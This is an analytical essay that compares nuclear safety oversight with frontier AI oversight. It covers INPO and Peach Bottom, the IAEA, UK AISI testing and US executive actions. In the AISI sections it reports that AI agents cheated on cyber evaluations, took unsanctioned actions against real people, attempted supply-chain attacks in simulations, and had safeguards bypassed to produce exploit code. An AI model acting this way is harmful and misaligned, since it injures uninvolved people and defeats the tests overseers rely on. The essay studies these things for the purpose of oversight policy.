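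One outsider, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), does see the evaluations, because it made access to INPO's reports a condition of insurance. NEIL is sponsored by the utilities and covers damage to plants and part of the cost of buying electricity when a reactor is out of action. It has a financial reason to care about poor evaluations, since it loses money when a badly run plant has to close. Insurers that cover the industry's liability to other people did not receive the reports.

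Otherwise INPO works through peer pressure. This can succeed because a serious accident at any nuclear plant would damage every company that owns one. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account of the institute, refers to this shared risk. Rees calls the arrangement communitarian regulation and judges it largely favourably.

INPO, a private body, did not replace the NRC, though the NRC relied on it at one point. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar and more thorough work. Such inspections could miss equipment problems. After extensive equipment failures at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which an NRC team had inspected in 1984, the NRC went back to examining hardware. By 1990 the NRC's rules kept the two systems well separated. Its inspectors had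 to read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but they could not take copies or use them as grounds for enforcement.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. INPO's dealings with the company would normally have stayed secret. They became public because INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988, and John Austin, the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Pate had asked the company to forward the letter, which criticized Austin at length.

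In December 1984, INPO's team found clear evidence that performance was declining. It told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and that the plant's own managers expected head office to undermine them if they took strong action. A year later, the next team recorded 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. INPO placed Peach Bottom in the lowest category, where it had put only three others after evaluating 44 plants since its previous visit.

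The company's managers came well prepared to the exit meeting in January 1986. They successfully challenged four or five findings, and the discussion stayed on those. Pate wrote to Everett afterwards that the company was using its knowledge to defend the status quo. Even if a fifth of the 431 items were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have about 345, significantly more than most plants. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response, that it was meant to help INPO improve its inspections, and that an extensive improvement programme already existed in draft.

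INPO had few other means of pressure. Its officials reminded the company that members commit to striving for excellence and questioned whether it was doing so. They scheduled evaluations earlier than usual. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the two executives about an incident with the control rods. That autumn the plant moved up one category.

The NRC had legal powers but was hardly more successful. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep on duty, according to the NRC's later review of the company's plans to restart the plant. A year later the NRC issued a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed operators, in addition to three earlier penalties. In November 1986 the NRC's chairman met Everett privately, much as Pate had done.

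Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and once kept an engineer out of the area around the controls. The engineers told the company's managers what they had seen, without effect, and finally told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the regional office received the information on 24 March 1987, and on 31 March the NRC ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that, by the time of the order, investigators had confirmed that operators had slept in the control room, left it unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to their work.

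Inspectors from both bodies had found plenty of symptoms, but people who worked alongside the crews every night discovered how bad things were. This supports the permanent, employee-level access that, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026. The engineers first reported to the company that was paying them, and nothing happened. Their reports were useful because they could also go to a regulator with the power to act, which suggests that outside evaluators need the same option.

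The shutdown cost the company far more than any fine. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost at about $250 million for modifications, replacement electricity and the company's share of a later penalty, or 1,250 times the 1986 penalty. The order also shifted the burden of proof to the company, because neither reactor could restart until the NRC had approved a detailed plan.

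It did not immediately change the executives' minds. They asked INPO to assemble a panel of advisers from the industry, then sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly reviewing it with the panel. Three weeks later Pate told the board's committee directly that the company's approach to running reactors had not fundamentally changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. Austin met Pate in Atlanta to dispute this, and said that a consulting firm had found the problems to be unique to the plant. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated in the company's head office, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before.

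In September the executives gave the NRC's commissioners much the same account as Austin had given Pate. The commissioners did not accept it, and in October the NRC's staff deferred further review until the company produced a better plan. Meanwhile, INPO had evaluated the plant again and returned it to the lowest category. When INPO's team presented the results of its visits, Everett asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

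A dispute over documents that December shows the difference between the two bodies. INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation of the sleeping operators, which the company had apparently given to the NRC in August. The company refused. Pate called Austin, insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and after a long conversation got permission for one INPO manager to read the papers at head office. The file was about seven inches thick and contained no written analysis. It described worse conduct than the company had reported to INPO, and at least one witness said everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

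Pate's letter to the board was the strongest measure INPO had left. He wrote that the operators had been made scapegoats while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable, and that moving the same managers into new positions would not help. INPO's method depends on confidentiality, but he wanted the letter sent to every director and to the outside organisations where disclosure would hurt most: NEIL, the other companies that owned shares in Peach Bottom, and the NRC.

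Everett and Austin retired in March 1988. The NRC's review gives no reason for their departure, and how much the letter contributed is uncertain because a year with both reactors idle would have weakened any chief executive. The letter more clearly influenced the restart plan, which the company revised in April partly in response to INPO's recommendations. By March 1989 the company had replaced managers from shift manager up to chief executive, with about half of the new ones coming from outside, according to notes on a commissioner's visit filed with Stello's paper. The NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history, and fining 33 present and former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. Unit 2 stayed shut until 22 May 1989 and Unit 3 until 11 December, according to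 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

INPO had told the company what was wrong 27 months before the shutdown but could not make it act. The NRC could, but it had also known for a long time that something was wrong, and it moved quickly only once it had evidence it could not explain away. Without the NRC's order, the directors could have gone on treating Pate's warnings as an argument between engineers. INPO was also needed, because the company might otherwise have restarted the plant with retrained operators and the same executives.

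Peach Bottom alone is not a fair test of INPO, since most plants never came near the lowest category and peer pressure may have been enough for them. The case also does little to support the fear that a private body will acquire powers nobody gave it. Pate pushed hard for changes at the top, but he directed his demands to the directors, who were entitled to make those changes. He even thought the company was adding too many monitors, which he believed would make managers feel less responsible, and he accused it of using the NRC's presumed wishes as a crutch.

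Later proposals to copy INPO have usually kept a regulator alongside the new body. For example, the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill asked whether oil and gas companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight" (*Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, Oil & Gas Journal).

### An authority that would have owned the uranium

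Weapons control began with a much more ambitious idea. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, led a committee on how to stop other countries from building atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led a board of consultants on the same question. The board's leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory. Their report rejected the obvious answer of letting each country run its own nuclear industry, subject to inspection.

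A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions as well as its equipment. Inspectors who only policed other people's work would fall behind them in technical knowledge, and able scientists would not want the job. As long as countries owned such plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to convert them to weapons use.

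The consultants therefore divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would control all uranium and thorium mining and own and run the plants that produced bomb material. It would also do its own research to stay at the frontier. Countries could use the safer materials under licence. This arrangement would make violations easier to detect. Because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, inspectors could treat any other mine as a violation without having to establish what the uranium was for.

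Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman appointed to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators and ruled out any veto over it in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and it would not give up its veto. It also expected that a body with a Western majority would control Soviet industry. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

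The plan failed for lack of consent. Its design would have met most of the objections to weak inspection, but it required a rival to give up control of an industry in return for a promise. Historians still disagree about whether any version could have succeeded, given that one side had the bomb and the other was working on it.

President Eisenhower proposed a smaller body in 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology, which gave countries a reason to join, and inspects how that technology is used. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, but does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers. The table compares the body that governments rejected with the one they accepted.

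| | Authority proposed in 1946 | IAEA inspection under the 1970 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Control uranium, run the dangerous plants, license safer uses | Check each state's accounts of its nuclear material |
| How early does it reach? | From the mine | From the stage at which uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment |
| What does its authority rest on? | A treaty that ends national control | A treaty, and an agreement with each state |
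| What happens on refusal? | Punishment that no country can veto | A report to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto |

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

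A store that opens with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships 25 kg should hold 205 kg. If inspectors measure 204.5 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing half kilogram. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. In a plant that handles 800 kg a year, a 1% measurement error equals that amount, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. The accounting works because plutonium has to be somewhere, but it can't reveal material that was never recorded.

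### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. Their job there was only to check the material the government had declared, and they found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had previously had no reason to enter.

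The IAEA's board responded by openly extending the agency's mandate. In 1992 it affirmed that the agency could demand "special inspections" at undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state declares much more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access at short notice. Inspectors may also sample surfaces and soil for traces of undeclared work. These changes were a considerable improvement, but they took six years from the discovery, and because each state decides whether to accept the protocol, the countries with most to hide could stay out. Iran applied it provisionally from late 2003 and stopped in early 2006, when its dispute with the agency went to the Security Council.

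North Korea was a different kind of failure, because there the inspectors caught the discrepancy. In 1992 the government admitted to separating a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion, but samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear centre that appeared to hold waste from the undeclared work, and North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The IAEA's board formally called for a special inspection in February 1993, and within weeks North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

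The agency had no powers left except to report the matter to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

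More access would have helped inspectors in Iraq, and the Additional Protocol provides some of it. In North Korea, the inspectors needed someone able and willing to act on what they already knew. The IAEA was in a similar position to INPO after INPO's 1985 evaluation, but INPO had the support of a regulator that could close the plant. The IAEA depended on the UN Security Council, whose members disagreed, and no one had comparable power over North Korea's government. The agency's findings still gave other governments early warning and the basis for a deal that delayed the plutonium programme for years, but it could not control how those governments responded.

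### An atomic agency for AI

Some comparisons with the IAEA came from the AI industry. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. For projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, this body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

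Belfield's more detailed proposal is for an International AI Agency with the IAEA's dual mandate of spreading research, access and benefits while also setting safeguards and monitoring compliance. The agency would certify national regulatory systems and leave governments to license companies. As a last stage, those national systems might require approval before training runs. The agency would start from the existing network of AI safety institutes, which would run common evaluations and gradually agree on safeguards at international summits. Monitoring would follow, then trial inspections of data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

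For countries that decline, he adds a Secure Chips Agreement, a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced AI chips. To enforce this, governments would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry, then check at random that chips are where their owners say they are. One technique is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The check does not show the auditor what the chip is computing.

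Belfield bases the analogy on the physical requirements of frontier training, which needs enormous and visible infrastructure. A run in 2030 might take tens of millions of today's chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. By his count, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Refusing to supply a country should therefore be easier with chips than it was with centrifuge parts.

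Another of Belfield's proposals resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946 more than the IAEA. A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training itself in a few secure facilities. As with the Atomic Development Authority, the dangerous work would move to a common owner. But Baruch's plan included the Soviet Union from the start, at least on paper, whereas Belfield's partnership would reach agreements with adversaries only in its final phase. That would make it easier to set up but less effective against a race between the two sides.

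### Where the nuclear comparisons break

The IAEA's bookkeeping depends on plutonium being in only one place at a time. A thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so an inventory would still balance after the theft. Chips can be counted, and Belfield is right to build on them, but a count shows only what someone could have trained. Inspectors know roughly what bomb-grade uranium could do, but finding ten thousand chips in use does not tell them whether the chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

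Compute thresholds also go out of date much faster than plutonium thresholds. Physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits, so 8 kg has been a usable warning level for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Belfield's domestic and international schemes both have this weakness.

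Speed is a separate difficulty. An evaluation every 17 months suits a reactor that will run for decades, and INPO and the NRC had more than two years to lose patience with Philadelphia Electric. Agents at OpenAI resumed forbidden behaviour within days of a restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people may fail to check AI systems either because they do not understand what they have built or because other systems build the next one faster than anyone can examine it. Nuclear inspectors had to deal with secrecy, but hardly ever with a plant that had changed fundamentally between visits. To have the same chance of finding a problem, an AI oversight body would have to be present almost continuously.

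INPO's model also depends on its members competing little with one another. In the 1980s American utilities mostly held regional monopolies, so a utility could tell the others about a faulty valve without losing customers. Utilities had strong reason to fear one another's accidents but little reason to fear one another's success, whereas frontier developers have good reason to fear both. Developers can share news of a security hole without giving up much, as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts after the Hugging Face incident suggests. But a full account of how a model was trained would help a rival a great deal. INPO relied on keeping information from the public, which would not protect an AI developer's secrets from rivals, because those rivals would be fellow members.

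The IAEA deals with governments, so its model also fits private developers poorly. A government signs the treaty and is responsible for everything on its territory. An AI agency built the same way could reach a company only through the state where it trains its models, and that state may regard the company as a national asset. Belfield's sanction would work best on countries that have to import chips and least well on the United States, where several of the leading developers are based and whose export controls the scheme builds on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar gap, since its inspection duty applies to states without the bomb, but its purpose was to stop more states from getting one. If the danger comes from what the leading developers do next, an agency on this model would focus its inspections on the countries that contribute least to that danger.

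Rival states sometimes accept inspections on their own territory. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987. Both governments already had the missiles, each knew roughly how many the other had, and inspectors could count them.

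## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without legal power

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before the public can use them, but only if the developer agrees. It has nothing comparable to the regulator that worked alongside INPO's evaluators and could shut a reactor, or to the treaty that gives the IAEA's inspectors their rights. This makes AISI the clearest case of a public body confined to shared functions.

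The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the staff as scientists, not politicians, and said their work was based on partnerships with the leading companies.

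AISI has more money than similar bodies elsewhere. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint put its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Its American counterpart has about an eighth of that budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But AISI has no enforcement powers, so it can't demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release.

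### How an evaluation runs

AISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers give it access to models before release. Because no statute governs this access, each developer decides when to hand over a model and in what state. The version AISI tests may differ from the one the public gets. For example, AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5 used a pre-release snapshot, according to its list of publications. AISI needs no agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download, and it has tested several, but it must wait until they are released.

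OpenAI has described the conditions of one AISI cyber evaluation. The testers told AI agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI also ran the model without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't remove these filters, so measuring what a model can do without them depends on the developer's help.

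AISI has found that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a tight compute limit can underestimate what a model can do. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score.

Staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and developers can use AISI's findings to fix weaknesses before release. One measure of progress is how long AISI's testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. AISI publishes some results on individual models and summarises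 others in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from which it deliberately omits policy recommendations.

AISI's own testing has also gone wrong. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI identified 19 such events. According to OpenAI, two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI published a technical report on the incident and later tightened the security of its test environment. The people targeted had not agreed to the risk. An institute with wider access would run more such tests, so someone would also need to supervise the institute.

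### GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, and published its findings in a post on 28 September. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Some of this was already public, because the security company Socket had described AISI's evaluation earlier in September.

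OpenAI's own tests had given a more favourable impression. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct, since the two tests put the model in different situations. But without AISI's test, the public would have had less reason to doubt that the improvement held everywhere. Outside testing can provide this benefit without any power over the developer beyond access.

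AISI could report its findings to OpenAI, brief British ministers and publish. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, according to OpenAI's system card. Misbehaviour in a simulation does not prove that this decision was wrong. But even if AISI had believed it was, it would have had no legal power to stop the launch, delay it until OpenAI had explained the behaviour, or require another safeguard.

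### Confirmed and reported refusals

Complaints about access began soon after the institute was founded. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, developers had voluntarily agreed to testing before deployment. In 2024 Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get access to some models, and the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about this, according to Computer Weekly. Politico's report was a press claim about unpublished arrangements, so it is weak evidence that any particular company broke its commitment. In May that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that voluntary access was failing to provide adequate assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers.

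By August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan was saying that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within weeks, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. This was the first time AISI had been left out of such testing for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete played down the loss, pointing out that AISI had tested Astra and that its relationships let it test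 a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek outlet Enikos in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The company presented the restriction as temporary and did not object to British testing itself, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation.

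In late September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official defended the request on the grounds that these were American companies. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Some outlets state as fact that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. OpenAI also declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the request.

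On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The table separates what officials have confirmed from what only the press has reported.

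| Model | Did AISI have access before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some models up to 2024 | Reportedly not | Press report, and concern among MPs |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | AISI director's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | AISI director's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not | Press reports, and an official's confirmation of the US request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October | Minister's statement |

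On this evidence, developers have rarely refused AISI outright. The more serious weakness is that AISI's access also depends on the developers' home government. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, asked how long the restored access would last, told Bloomberg that with someone else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain regained access through diplomacy, and AISI had no procedure for appealing the loss and no sanction to threaten.

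### The bill that has not come

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted the pledge and complained that no bill had followed. The government had also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to ControlAI. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported a YouGov poll finding that three-quarters of the public supported giving the institute regulatory powers.

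Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and pressure on the government grew after the Hugging Face incident. In August Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if circumstances required it. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, citing the scale and seriousness of AI's threats to human rights. The government had meanwhile rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

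A bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that month would go much further than compulsory testing. The bill, which ControlAI drafted, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or subvert human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system. Those powers would apply before training begins. But this was a private member's bill without government support, and such bills rarely become law.

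The government's plans were more modest. In October Narayan proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill that might cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She told ITPro that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

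In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much stronger legislation, which the Society for Computers & Law summarised in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to:

- require independent checks of developers' safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
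- delay or prohibit deployment
- suspend services whose risks the developer cannot control

Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk was acceptable. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Each body would have a different source of legitimacy, but together they would have comprehensive powers, since the regulator could stop work during training.

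AISI was growing more worried. In a letter that Burnham described to MPs on 30 November, it judged, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham responded with more money for testing and other defences, and with a plan for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but they could still decline.

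Four days later, King Charles hosted technology executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where he first convened them in September. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the ten principles, which describe prudence at the frontier as common sense and call for human responsibility where the stakes are highest. The principles also state that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

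The companies' commitment is less clear. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them signatories but adds that it is uncertain how binding the text is. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that none of them formally signed. In any case, the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that helped with the drafting, said the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The September meeting may have done more for oversight than the principles. Narayan said a recent summit with the king helped bring about the talks that restored AISI's access.

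### Whether compulsion would cost AISI its access

The main argument against giving AISI legal powers is that it would learn less if it had them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow bill on frontier safety but warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. This concern is reasonable, because companies have let AISI attack their internal monitoring systems, which are far removed from the products they sell. A company that feared a fine might hand over only what the law required and have its lawyers review every answer first.

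ControlAI would nevertheless make AISI the regulator. The Bloomberg columnist also favours giving AISI more authority, because a bad result from a government tester could lead more directly to enforcement. The Commons committee proposes separate bodies, which would preserve more of the companies' trust, but only if companies believed the two were separate. If everything AISI learned went straight to the regulator, developers would soon treat them as one. A British law could protect what companies volunteer, as the NRC's rules protected INPO's evaluations, while letting the regulator demand its own access.

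Even a well-drafted British law would have limited reach over American companies. Its most obvious sanction would be barring a model from the British market until the developer allowed a test. For a model on general sale, such as Claude Opus 5.5, this would give the developer a commercial reason to resist pressure from Washington, or at least to ask for an exception. It would have made no difference in the one confirmed refusal, which concerned Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to anyone in Britain.

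## The US executive in 2026: from voluntary review to a stopped release

American developers also hand over their models for testing by agreement. But the American testers, unlike AISI's, belong to the Commerce Department, which can restrict what companies export. In June 2026 the department used that power, and two of Anthropic's models came off the market three days after their release. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that kept government testing voluntary.

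### The testers and Executive Order 14409

The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Under agreements from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include some frontier developers.

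For about a year, a compulsory system existed alongside these agreements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey from that period, describes the arguments against the order's legality as weak, but notes that the Commerce Department had mostly used this power for one-off industry surveys and never for continuous reporting. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

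Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, added a second voluntary review. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Several departments develop a classified benchmark for a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be banks or power companies that want to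 repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

The 30 days come before the first outside release of any kind, although summaries often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may then have exclusive access to the model. Industry representatives had argued against a longer review because it would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

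The review is also limited to cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The order does not address a developer's own use of its model. Under section 3(c), nothing in the part on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing such models.

Much of the system is secret. Semafor reported that officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August and briefed companies three days later, but would not say whether they would publish it. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House then decided to keep it secret. She accepts that some technical details should be classified, but points out that the US has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment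 secret. Companies could therefore work out for themselves whether the export rules covered them, whereas under Executive Order 14409 a developer can find out only by asking.

De Mooy also mentions a report that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the report is right, Americans can no longer expect their own government's testers to publicly correct a developer's claims, as AISI did with Astra.

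### The Fable 5 shutdown, day by day

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including cyber classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

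Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

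Lutnick had therefore set a condition, effective immediately, that Anthropic could meet only by shutting the models down, though he had not ordered a complete shutdown.

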